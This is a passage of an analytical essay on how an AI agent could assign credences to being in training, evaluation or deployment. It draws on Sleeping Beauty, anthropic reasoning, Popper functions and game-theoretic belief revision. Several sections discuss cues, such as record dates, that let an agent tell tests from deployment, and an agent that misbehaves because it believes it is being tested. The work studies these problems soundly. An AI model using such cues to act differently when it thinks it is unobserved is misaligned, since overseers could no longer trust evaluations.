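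It doesn't pass the other way. In the version of the example where one test in ten contains a customer record, with the original prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose the designer assumes that evaluators only replay old records.

| Location | Any customer record | Dated today | Dated earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Deployment | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
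| Total | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

The column for any customer record has positive entries for both evaluation and deployment. An agent that notices only that it has a record ends, as before, with a credence in deployment of 0.25. An agent that also reads the date ends with a credence of 0.002 / 0.032, or about 0.06, if the record is old, and 1 if it is dated today. If an evaluator has refreshed the dates to make the test more realistic, this second agent is certain that it is deployed when it is actually being evaluated. An audit of only the column for any customer record would miss this problem.

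Restricted regularity can fail in the same way. Suppose the company introduces a new record format, and the prior gives every location zero probability of producing it. "A customer record" still has probability 0.04, but the agent's update on a record in the new format is undefined.

The designer therefore has to check positivity at the level of detail on which the agent actually updates. Making the agent ignore dates and formats would be safe, but it would throw away good evidence, since an old record really does suggest a test. For an agent that reads everything, the relevant cells are whole transcripts. There are far too many to inspect one by one, so the designer needs a formula that never produces a zero. One option is to take the original likelihoods, scale them down by 1%, and spread that 1% over all transcripts according to a fixed distribution Q that is positive everywhere:

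P_new(transcript | L) = 0.99 × P_old(transcript | L) + 0.01 × Q(transcript)

Suppose Q assigns a total probability of 0.05 to records dated today. Their likelihood becomes 0.0005 in training and evaluation and 0.0797 in deployment. After seeing such a record, the agent's credence in deployment is about 0.95 instead of 1, and later evidence can lower it. The formula doesn't change P(L), so it protects only locations whose prior is already positive.

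### What a language model's probabilities cover

Language models already use a formula that never produces a zero, at least on paper. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so every finite string also has a positive probability. A model that samples from the full distribution could in principle write any such string.

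Softmax gives a distribution over text, which doesn't show that the model has a regular prior about its location. Even if the model's probability for a prompt were an average over training, evaluation and deployment, weighted by its credences, every prompt could have positive probability while deployment had weight zero. This happened in the worked example once tests could contain customer records. Asking the model where it is doesn't help either, because softmax guarantees a positive probability for the answer "deployment", just as it does for "Tuesday". Whether such answers reveal a belief has to be tested.

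Many systems also do not sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.9, the system keeps the first three, rescales them to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and never writes the fourth.

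Those zeros apply to the text the model writes, not to its probabilities for incoming text. Such zeros matter as evidence when another model writes the incoming text. For example, an evaluator might have a language model play the customer with top-p sampling, which would make some sentences that a human customer could type impossible in the test. An agent would have grounds to rule out the combination of that simulator and those sentences a priori if it knew the simulator's exact settings, but if it only suspected a simulator, assigning zero would be as risky as the zero for today's date.

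Computer arithmetic also turns some positive probabilities into zero. A message of 100 tokens, each with probability 10^-12 given the ones before, has probability 10^-1200, which is positive. But the usual 64-bit floating-point format has no positive number smaller than about 5 × 10^-324, so a program that multiplies the probabilities together gets exactly zero at the 27th token. In the 32-bit format, the product becomes zero at the fourth token.

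The standard remedy is to add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The natural logarithm of 10^-12 is about −27.6, so the whole message has a log probability of about −2,763, which any of these formats can store. Suppose the message has probability 10^-1200 in both training and evaluation and 10^-1199 in deployment, and the agent starts with the original prior. Direct multiplication gives 0 / 0. With logarithms, the program can subtract the largest logarithm from each one before converting back, which preserves the ten-to-one ratio. The credence in deployment is then 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53.

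An agent that updates after every token and rescales its credences each time never has to store the probability of the whole message, but its credence in a location can still round to zero. If it starts with credence 0.1 that it is deployed, and each token is a thousand times as likely in a test as in deployment, the 64-bit credence becomes exactly zero at the 108th token. The agent is then in the same position as one whose designer set that credence to zero at the start, although no evidence has ruled deployment out. Storing the natural logarithm of the odds, about −748 at that point, keeps the credence positive, so later messages can still raise it.

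## Assigning a prior over one's own location

The worked example used a prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without justifying it. A designer can start to justify such numbers by counting runs. If a developer is certain to run a system 1,000 times in tests and 4,000 times for customers, and an instance has no evidence about which run it is, 0.8 is a natural credence for it to have that it is in deployment. Counting is harder if the developer has not yet decided whether to release the system, because philosophers disagree about how an uncertain number of instances should affect an agent's credences.

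The disagreement is possible because facts about the world don't settle one's own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives John Perry's example of an amnesiac in a library who can believe every word of his own biography without realising that it is about him. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) argues that AI agents are justified in a similar uncertainty if people routinely run tests that the agents can't distinguish from deployment. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, suggests that developers should perhaps build this uncertainty into powerful systems, but leaves open whether a system needs it to be corrigible (willing to accept correction).

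### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes the standard test case. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Nobody tells her what day it is. The problem is to decide how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

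Elga answers 1/3:

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. So "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" deserve equal credence.
2. The researchers wake her on Monday either way, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" deserve equal credence.
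3. These are the only three possibilities, so each has credence 1/3, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

"Halfers" answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and she divides the other half equally between the two tails wakings. The difficulty is that if she then learns that it is Monday and conditionalizes, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

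*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) states the general principle behind each answer. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent gives each possible world its ordinary probability, then treats itself as a random member of a chosen group of observers in that world, called the reference class. Beauty's answer is then 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. A world with twice as many observers then gets twice the weight, so her answer is 1/3.

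### A thousand tests and a possible deployment

Suppose a developer will run a system 1,000 times in tests. With probability 0.4, the developer will then deploy it for 10,000 runs. Otherwise there will be no more runs. An instance knows all this but has no evidence about which run it is.

Self-indication weights each kind of run by its expected number. There are 1,000 tests and an expected 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 deployment runs, so the credence in deployment is 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8. Self-sampling keeps the probability of release at 0.4 and divides it equally among the 11,000 runs that occur if there is a release, so the credence in deployment is 0.4 × 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.36.

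| Where the instance is | Expected runs | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test, with no release to follow | 600 | 0.12 | 0.600 |
| In a test, with a release to follow | 400 | 0.08 | 0.036 |
| In deployment | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.364 |

Long-run frequencies don't determine which is right. If the developer ran many such projects, 80% of all runs would be in deployment, but the average share per project would be only 36%. Armstrong makes the same point about Beauty, who gets a different answer depending on whether she counts wakings or experiments.

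The best argument for self-indication is that when the instance learns it is in a test, its credence that the developer will release the system becomes 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, which matches the developer's own figure. Under self-sampling, it becomes 0.036 / 0.636, or about 0.06. The instance is then 94% sure that there will be no release, even though the developer has not yet decided and the test has no bearing on the decision.

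Self-sampling looks better before the instance learns anything. It leaves the probability of release at 0.4, whereas self-indication raises it to 0.88 merely because the instance exists. If the planned deployment were ten million runs, self-indication would make the instance more than 99.9% sure that the developer had chosen release. In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr defends 1/3 as Beauty's credence in heads but accepts a limit of this kind. Dorr thinks her credence should be 1/2 if she were the only rational being in the universe and tails doubled the length of her conscious life. A credence of 1/3 in that case would require an implausible bias towards populous worlds.

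Self-sampling also depends on the reference class. Suppose the class includes 100,000 runs of other models, which will happen whether or not the developer releases this system. Runs of this system then make up a larger share of the class if it is released, so being one of them is evidence of a release. The credence in deployment rises from 0.36 to about 0.79. Under self-indication, the credence remains 0.8.

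Bets don't show which credence is right either, since agents with different credences can make the same choices. Suppose Beauty can bet on tails each time she wakes. A thirder who considers only the effects of her present choice gives tails a credence of 2/3 and counts one win if the coin lands tails. A halfer who also counts the identical choice on the other waking gives tails 1/2 and counts two wins. Both find the same odds acceptable. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes several attempts to decide between the two positions, including a more complex game in which, according to its designer, the thirder decides wrongly. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both answers in favour of a hybrid.

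A designer who only wants to avoid zero priors doesn't have to choose between self-indication and self-sampling. With a finite number of runs, either principle gives deployment a positive prior as long as the release has positive probability. If that probability were one in a million, deployment's prior would be about 0.00001 under self-indication and about 0.0000009 under self-sampling.

### When the agent's own policy prevents deployment

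In practice, the probability of release may depend on what the agent does. In the simulation problems that Tewolde and colleagues study, the agent reaches deployment only if it acts as intended in every simulated round. If it has even a small chance of misbehaving in each round, its probability of reaching deployment falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

Suppose the developer runs all 1,000 tests and releases the system only if it passes every one. An agent that misbehaves at random in 1% of tests passes them all with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Self-indication gives deployment a credence of about 0.0004, and self-sampling about 0.00004. An agent that always misbehaves never passes, so no possible world contains a deployed instance and both principles give deployment a credence of exactly zero. An agent that always behaves well is certain to pass, and both principles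 give deployment a credence of 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.91, because they disagree only when the number of instances is uncertain.

The credence in deployment is zero only if the agent is certain about both its own policy and the developer's. If there is one chance in a thousand that the developer releases the system despite a failed test, the credence is about 0.01 under self-indication and about 0.0009 under self-sampling.

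Assigning zero probability to being deployed can also be circular. Suppose the agent misbehaves because it is certain that it is in a test. Its misbehaviour prevents its release, which makes the certainty correct. Joint regularity allows a designer to exclude a combination only on grounds that are independent of the agent's credences, but here the agent's credence helps make it true that the agent is never deployed. The designer can't fix the policy first and then calculate the prior, because the policy may depend on the prior. Similarly, in the absent-minded driver problem, a driver's chance of being at a given junction depends on how he chooses to drive.

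### Evidence about this instance

When a system runs as thousands of instances, "the system receives a customer record" could mean that some instance receives one or that this instance does. "Some instance sees a plain prompt" and "some instance sees a customer record" can both be true, and with 11,000 runs they probably are, so they can't be cells of the same partition. The three cells of the worked example must be "this instance sees a plain prompt", "this instance sees grading text" and "this instance sees a customer record".

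An audit could miss a zero if it checked the agent's credence that some instance sees the evidence, rather than its credence that this instance does. Suppose only deployment can produce a customer record, and one deployment run in ten does. An agent assigns probability 0.4 to a release but is certain that it is in a test. Because a release would involve many runs, its credence that some instance sees a customer record is almost exactly 0.4, which looks safe. But its credence that this instance sees one is zero, so if a record arrives, its update is undefined.

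The two readings also carry different amounts of information. Suppose instead that customer records appear in one test in a hundred and one deployment run in ten, and that an agent starts with a credence of 0.8 that it is deployed. Learning "this instance sees a record" raises that credence to 0.08 / 0.082, or about 0.98. "Some instance sees a record" has a probability of about 0.99996 if the tests are the only runs, and practically 1 if there is a release, so learning only that leaves the credence at 0.8.

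The "some instance" reading matters when the evidence is very specific. Suppose each run, in testing or deployment, has the same tiny probability p of containing a particular long transcript. The probability that some instance reads it is about 1,000p without a release and 11,000p with one. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.4 in a release and conditionalizes on "some instance reads this transcript" moves to 0.88. If it then divides that 0.88 equally among the 11,000 runs, its credence that it is in deployment is 0.8. Under the self-sampling assumption, that credence started at 0.36. The agent has therefore reached the self-indication answer by reading the transcript, which is odd because the transcript is equally likely in both locations.

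Dorr uses an example of this kind against halfers. Beauty's room has a skylight, and the weather can be in any of n equally likely states, independently on each day. When she wakes and sees state m, she learns that she wakes at least once in that weather. This is more likely if she wakes twice. Conditionalizing on it gives

P(heads | she wakes at least once in weather m) = n / (3n − 1)

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 if there is only one kind of weather, 2/5 if there are two, and about 0.34 if there are ten. Dorr finds it absurd that irrelevant weather should matter. If Beauty wakes with her eyes closed and knows that whatever she sees will lower her credence, she has no reason to wait until she looks to lower it. Dorr's explanation is that a statement about what happens at least once omits the self-locating part of the evidence. In the agent's case, "this instance reads this transcript"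 has probability p in every run, so learning it doesn't change the agent's credence in deployment.

This solution assumes that "this instance" picks out one run. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* objects that if Beauty is an AI whose entire Monday experience recurs exactly on Tuesday, she cannot uniquely identify "today". According to the post, "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" then can't be exclusive alternatives, and the answer is 1/2. The objection doesn't affect an instance with a unique transcript, because such an instance can replace "this instance" with "the run that received this transcript".

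An agent's credences about its location also have to change with time. At nine o'clock, an agent with a reliable clock should give "it is one minute past nine" a credence of zero, and a minute later it should be certain of it. Conditionalization can't raise a credence from zero, so the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it "clearly inadequate" for self-locating propositions. He and Chris Meacham independently proposed the same replacement. The problem doesn't arise if a run's location is fixed by the purpose for which someone started it, because that location doesn't change as the minutes pass. A designer still has to keep "this is my first message" out of the beliefs that the agent can never revise.

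### Indifference between identical instances

A principle of fairness between instances might rule out zero credences. Elga proposes such a principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, using a story. Dr. Evil, safe in his moon base, receives a message saying that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message, and his captors will torture him unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should have equal credence in being himself and being the duplicate, and so should surrender.

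A centred world is a possible world with a designated individual and time. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the designated individuals can't tell their situations apart. Elga's rule is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". It doesn't require someone to give equal credence to being an ordinary person and to being a deluded brain in a vat in some other possible world.

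The argument for it uses a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no influence on the duplication, so it tells Al nothing about who he is. Let a be his credence, on waking, that he is Al. Then

P(heads | heads and Al, or tails and duplicate) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

Elga argues that this should be 0.1, which is true only if a = 1/2. To show it, he imagines that the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. According to Elga, this person has learned nothing about the toss, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be certain of heads however the coin had landed,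 and wrong nine times out of ten.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular, because waking is irrelevant to the toss only if Al was already indifferent about who he was. According to the formula, if Al's credence that he is Al were 0.9, waking up would be strong evidence that the coin had landed heads, and his credence in heads would be 0.5.

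Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee positive credences, because it also holds when every credence it compares is zero. Elga's general proof divides by the credence in being one or other of two similar individuals, so it needs that credence to be positive. The principle can, however, divide a positive credence in being one of a group equally among the group's members. If an agent gives credence 0.4 to being among 11,000 identical instances in one world, each instance gets 0.4 / 11,000.

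Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, gives a case where even Elga's rule fails. Leslie knows that she will wake twice in the night and can't tell the wakings apart. She also doesn't know the exact half-life of a new element, which could be any of uncountably many values, so each value has probability zero. A centred world specifies everything, including the half-life, so she gives each one credence zero. Leslie therefore satisfies Elga's rule even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is the second waking. Weatherson repairs the rule by applying it to broader properties, such as being in the first waking, whatever the half-life. Leslie must then give each waking credence 1/2.

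The repair doesn't help if there are infinitely many duplicates. Weatherson's Morgan learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many copies of her, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under indifference, she must give each number the same credence. As with infinitely many transcripts, that credence can only be zero, although she is certain to have one of the numbers. Similarly, an AI agent that applied indifference to 1,000 tests among infinitely many identical deployment runs would have zero total credence that it was in a test.

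Morgan's credences also violate countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities in any list of mutually exclusive possibilities, even an infinite list, add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose she has a second unknown number, chosen in the same way. Given any particular value of the first number, she is certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are not larger than that value, but likewise she is certain, given any particular value of the second, that the first is at least as large.

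Credences of zero can arise even if the number of copies is certain to be finite. In Weatherson's example, Odysseus is copied in batches, each twice as large as the last, until a die lands on six. The number of copies has no upper limit, and it grows so fast that indifference gives Odysseus a credence of zero in being the original. If he knows that he is among the first seven, the credence is 9/49, and it falls towards zero as the cut-off rises. A developer has a finite number of chips, so a designer can avoid these zeros by setting an upper limit on the number of runs.

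### Whether a zero is permissible

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that rationality requires an even split between identical instances, or any other split. On Adlam's account, someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only "superficially" self-locating uncertainty. A bodily process caused her to wake when she did, and her credences should reflect how that process works. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating. He and the duplicate both exist, and no process put him in one body instead of the other, so nothing determines what his credences should be.

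Nor can success at betting determine them. Adlam imagines five copies of a person who carry the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and whose captors feed them in proportion to their numbers. Each copy, before finding out anything about herself, bets on her own number. If the aim is to maximise the copies' total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If the aim is to give more weight to heavier copies, they should bet on 10. On this view, the credence in being a particular copy simply states how much the bettor cares about that copy:

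credence in being copy i = weight of copy i / sum of all the weights

The weight can be zero. In Adlam's example, an agent may reasonably ignore the winnings of Boltzmann brains, which are momentary brains that form by chance out of random matter, because these brains won't live to enjoy what they win.

Adlam allows that rationality may still constrain credences about whole worlds. In the agent's case, the probability of release could stay at 0.4 while the agent divides that 0.4 between test and deployment however it likes. Its credence in deployment could then be anything from 0 to 0.4, and 0 would be permissible even if there were 10,000 deployment runs.

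This permission covers only instances that can't tell themselves apart. Once an instance has read a transcript that no other run contains, it can ask whether the run with this transcript is a test or a customer session. The answer depends on a physical process, the routing of requests by the developer's servers. The uncertainty is now superficial, and if customers do send messages like those in the transcript, assigning zero credence to being in deployment is a mistake by Adlam's own standards.

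An agent that gives a possible situation zero credence before the first message can't reach a reasonable credence in it afterward by conditionalizing, even if the zero was permissible. Adlam could answer that the agent needn't conditionalize here. In criticising Elga's coma argument, Adlam denies that conditional credences in a purely self-locating case must match the credences an agent should have once the uncertainty is superficial. But this reply defends the zero by giving up conditionalization. A designer whose agent does conditionalize needs a positive prior for practical reasons, whether or not rationality requires one. And if Adlam is right that these credences measure concern, an agent with zero credence in being deployed gives no weight to the outcomes of deployed runs, which designers seldom want.

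### The Eternal Coin

Self-location also causes trouble for agents that reason about hypotheses with probability zero. In *The Eternal Coin*, Dorr describes a fair coin tossed every day through an infinite past and future. The agent can never get evidence about the results. Let H be heads today, F heads on every future day, and P heads on every past day. F and P both have probability zero, so the ratio formula gives no value for the credence in H given F. Dorr assumes, as Popper did, that such a conditional credence can have a value anyway.

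The obvious value is 1/2, because the tosses are independent. But indifference about the date suggests 1. If F is true, and the coin doesn't land heads on every day in history, there is a last day of tails followed by an endless run of heads. Today could be that last day, the first day of the run, the second, and so on. Given that today is either the last day of tails or one of the first n days of the run, an agent that is indifferent between these days has a credence of 1/(n + 1) that it is the last day of tails. This holds for every n, so the credence in tails today is zero.

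Dorr has another argument for 1 that doesn't use indifference. It has three premises:

- **Updating:** the agent's opinion about each toss stays the same overnight, except that it now thinks of today as yesterday.
- **Constancy:** the agent learns nothing relevant overnight, so its credences in claims about "today", "the past" and "the future" of the coin also stay the same.
- **Positivity:** given that P or F is true, each of them has positive credence.

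All the following credences are conditional on P or F. Let a be the credence that the coin lands heads either on every past day or on every day from today onwards. Let b be the credence that it lands heads either on every day up to and including today or on every future day. Dorr shows that the premises make the credence in H given F equal to a/b, and the credence in H given P equal to b/a. These are reciprocals and neither can exceed 1, so both equal 1.

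Positivity is a regularity requirement for hypotheses that already have probability zero. Restricted and joint regularity don't imply it, since they concern only unconditional probabilities. Someone who rejects positivity must treat an endless past run of heads as infinitely more likely than an endless future one, or the reverse, and Dorr sees no reason for either. Rejecting constancy to keep the answer at 1/2 is also hard to defend, because the odds of "heads from today onwards" against "heads on every past day" would have to quadruple every day without any new evidence. Constancy does fail if something might distinguish today from all other days, such as a gong that rings only once in history. The answer then depends on how the chances of the coin and the gong are related.

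No agent will ever observe F or P, but the puzzle matters to anyone who hopes to use conditional credences where the ratio formula fails. For a typical irregular sequence of heads and tails, Dorr accepts that the credence in each toss's outcome, given all the later ones, is 1/2. The agent must still set the odds that the sequence matches the past rather than the future, given that it matches one of them. Shifting the sequence by one day changes those odds by a factor of four, and Dorr knows of no non-arbitrary general rule for setting them.

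## What to do when evidence with probability zero arrives

The agent with the faulty prior assigns a credence of 2/3 to training, 1/3 to evaluation and zero to deployment. When a live customer record arrives, the ratio formula gives 0/0, but the agent still has to act. Philosophers and game theorists have devised several rules that produce a credence in this case, all of which depend on something the designer supplied before the record arrived.

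### Starting from conditional probabilities

The ratio formula takes unconditional probabilities and derives conditional ones. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi reversed the order. They began with a function P(A | B) of two propositions and defined the unconditional probability of A as its probability given something certain. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists six axioms for such a function. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, uses three main ones:

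1. P(B | B) = 1.
2. Given any B, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.
3. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C).

Let A be "deployment and a record", B be "a record" and C be everything that could happen. If P(B | C) is positive, axiom 3 reduces to the ratio formula. If P(B | C) is zero, the axiom does not determine P(A | B), and the designer chooses its value.

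Sometimes the axioms for Popper functions are enough to determine the conditional probability. In the original example, only deployment can produce a customer record. If the designer's list of possibilities leaves out records in training and in tests, every remaining situation with a record is a deployment, so P(deployment | record) = 1 even though the agent's prior for deployment was zero.

But the designer may have listed a record in a test as possible and given it probability zero, just like a record in deployment. Nothing then favours either location. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, points out that a Popper function's values for zero-probability conditions are logically independent of its unconditional probabilities. One can take those values from one function and everything else from another. A designer could combine the prior of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 with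 the opinions of a colleague who thinks every record is a replay, or of one who thinks every record comes from a customer.

The conditional credences constrain each other. Suppose the designer sets the credences given a record at 0.4 for deployment with a record dated today, 0.1 for deployment with an older record, and 0.5 for a test with an older record. By axiom 3, the credence in deployment given an older record must then be 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The designer has in effect written an ordinary prior over cases that were assigned probability zero.

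Easwaran, Hájek and de Finetti also hoped to rank events by conditional credences, for instance by comparing how likely each event is given that at least one of them happens. Thong's counterexample concerns events with positive probability. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is equally likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9, counting the endpoints. If the point 0.2 is removed from the first interval, anyone who ranks every possible event above the impossible must rank that interval slightly below the second, but the conditional credences are still 1/2 each.

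The same thing can happen with a short list. Suppose the agent is equally confident of "a plain prompt in training" and "a plain prompt in evaluation". It should be slightly more confident of "a plain prompt or a customer record in evaluation", which covers an extra possibility. If that extra possibility has probability zero, the conditional credences are again equal. Thong doesn't consider the counterexample decisive. A defender can still say that a lower conditional credence means a lower rank, provided they accept that equal conditional credences leave the order open.

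### Keeping a backup prior

Another approach gives the agent an explicit backup prior. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, represent beliefs by an ordered list of priors. When evidence arrives, the agent drops every prior that gave it probability zero and applies the ratio formula to the rest. The highest remaining prior then determines the agent's credences, and the lower ones only break ties.

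In their example, the main prior for a die gives each of the six faces 1/6, a backup gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and a second backup gives each of the eight corners 1/8. Landing on an edge is infinitely less likely than landing on a face, but someone who learns that the die has landed on an edge still has credences about which edge it is. Halpern describes the list of priors as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. When the agent observes something to which its current hypothesis gave probability zero, it discards that hypothesis and moves to the next.

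Suppose the agent's backup prior gives 0.3 to being in a test, 0.1 to being in deployment and 0.6 to a third situation in which a certain record never appears. The record appears in one test in ten and one deployment run in ten. The main prior gives the record probability zero, so when the record appears, the agent drops that prior and updates the backup instead. Its credence in deployment is then 0.25, the same as if the backup had been its only prior. Comparing priors in order also solves the ranking problem for short lists, because a backup that gives positive probability to a record appearing in evaluation breaks the tie.

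The designer still needs a form of regularity. If the list of priors for the die covered faces and edges but not corners, landing on a corner would have probability zero under every prior, and the update would fail as before. Blume and colleagues prevent this with an axiom that gives every state positive probability under at least one prior in the list.

For a finite set of possibilities, the choice between this method and Popper's is a matter of convenience. Halpern proves that the two correspond one to one if each backup covers only situations to which the priors above it give probability zero. The correspondence can fail for infinite sets. In an example that Halpern credits to Robert Stalnaker, every whole number has probability zero, but the members of any finite group become equally likely once the agent learns that the true number is in that group. No list of priors can reproduce this,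 because one of them would have to give every whole number the same positive probability.

More seriously, both methods take effect only when the evidence has probability zero. If tests can contain records, a record no longer has probability zero, so the agent keeps using its main prior, which assigns deployment probability zero. A thousand further messages, each ten times as likely in deployment as in a test, would not make it switch to the backup prior as long as a test could have produced them.

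### Taking the limit of small perturbations

Game theorists need beliefs about events with probability zero because a good strategy has to cover positions that players should never reach. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) required every decision, even at those positions, to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Whether a decision is optimal depends on what the player believes about how the game reached that position.

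Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* describes a way to obtain beliefs at positions that the players' strategies reach with probability zero. The method replaces those strategies with slightly perturbed ones that give every available choice positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives beliefs at every position. It then takes the limit of these beliefs as the perturbed strategies approach the original ones.

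To apply this to the agent, suppose that the combination of evaluation and a record has weight ε, and deployment and a record has weight ε². Then

P(deployment | record) = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε)

This tends to zero as ε shrinks, so the agent becomes certain that it is in a test. Swapping the weights gives 1 / (1 + ε), which tends to 1.

| ε | Credence in deployment if evaluation has weight ε and deployment ε² | Credence in deployment if evaluation has weight ε² and deployment ε |
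|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Both sequences of priors approach the same limit, which assigns 2/3 to training, 1/3 to evaluation and zero to a record. Weights of ε and 3ε would approach that limit too, but would give deployment a credence of 0.75 after the record arrives. The agent's credence therefore comes from the designer's choice of perturbation and not from the record.

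A designer could try to justify the choice by counting mistakes. Bonanno shows that, in games without random moves, beliefs obtained as limits correspond to a plausibility ranking of everything that might happen, fixed in advance and shared by all the players. Each unexpected action makes what follows less plausible, much as each extra factor of ε does. Suppose a record enters a test if one employee copies the wrong file, while the agent is deployed only if one employee approves the wrong model and another fails to notice. One mistake is more plausible than two, so the agent should conclude that it is in a test.

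Real mistakes happen at different rates, so two together can be more likely than another one alone. If employees copy the wrong file one time in a thousand, and each of the other two lapses happens independently one time in ten, the pair has probability 1/100 and is ten times as likely as the single mistake. The credence in deployment should then be about 0.91. The limit puts it at 0 because it treats any two mistakes as infinitely less likely than one.

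In game theory, Milchtaich (2023) objects in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* that sequential equilibrium forces a "single, arbitrary belief system" on the players, and proposes a version that doesn't. Kreps and Ramey (1987) found in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that there may be no single conjecture about the opponents' strategies that justifies the limit beliefs, even though each belief in the sequence follows from one. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that such a conjecture always exists for the limit.

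### Relief for one update

Earman argues that the standard repairs only postpone the problem. A Popper function, for example, can have a value for every condition except an impossible one. But after the agent learns F, its new credence in A given B is P(A | B and F), which has no value if B contradicts F. The new function therefore no longer covers every possible condition, and the agent has to choose another before the next surprise. Many functions would fit its current credences, so Earman calls the instruction to choose one "empty advice".

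Combining Popper's approach with Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence helps a little, because a Popper function supplies the conditional credences that Jeffrey's rule lacks for cells with prior probability zero. But the update produces new unconditional credences, possibly with new zeros, and the agent must again choose a conditional function to go with them.

The agent could also start with a regular prior and never become certain of anything it observes. Updating by Jeffrey's rule would then keep its credences regular. Earman agrees that a theory should allow for uncertain learning, but finds it self-serving to require that all learning be uncertain, as if the agent had to make all its observations by "dim, flickering candle light".

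The complaint about repeated updates is weaker for an agent whose evidence is the exact text of its transcript. A transcript only grows, so a later one never contradicts an earlier one. The agent can therefore keep its original Popper function and condition it on the whole transcript each time, instead of replacing the function after every message. Halpern has a related result for games in which players forget nothing, so that each new piece of evidence narrows down the last. Under standard assumptions, an ordered list of priors can reproduce any conditional beliefs for such evidence. The complaint applies in full only if the agent has to retract evidence, for example if it recorded "I am being graded" and later finds that a student had pasted in a marking scheme.

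The complaint about arbitrariness is harder to answer. Earman wants Bayesians either to prove that the revised credences are the only ones possible or to justify the choice. Such a proof exists in special cases. In quantum mechanics, becoming certain of the result of some yes-or-no measurements fixes an agent's credences about every other measurement on the system, even if the result had prior probability zero. Similarly, a record that could only occur in deployment settles the agent's location.

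In ordinary cases, Earman suggests looking for further principles, such as changing one's credences as little as possible, or for solutions suited to a particular inquiry. The remaining option, letting each agent revise as it likes, would undermine the hope that agents who share enough evidence will come to agree. That hope is one of the main attractions of Bayesianism as an account of science.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

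A Popper function or a backup prior can help an agent whose designer assigned probability zero to deployment, but not an agent that has no concept of deployment, because both tools cover only hypotheses the agent can already represent. The second agent needs to add deployment to its hypotheses and adopt a new prior over the larger set, and conditionalization provides no way to do either.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* explains that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between its credences in the old, mutually exclusive ones should stay the same. Suppose an agent assigns credence 2/3 to training and 1/3 to evaluation, then learns that deployment exists. If it assigns deployment a credence of x, the others become (1 − x) × 2/3 and (1 − x) × 1/3. With x =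 0.1, the credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prior in the original example. But the rule doesn't determine x, and even x = 0 satisfies it.

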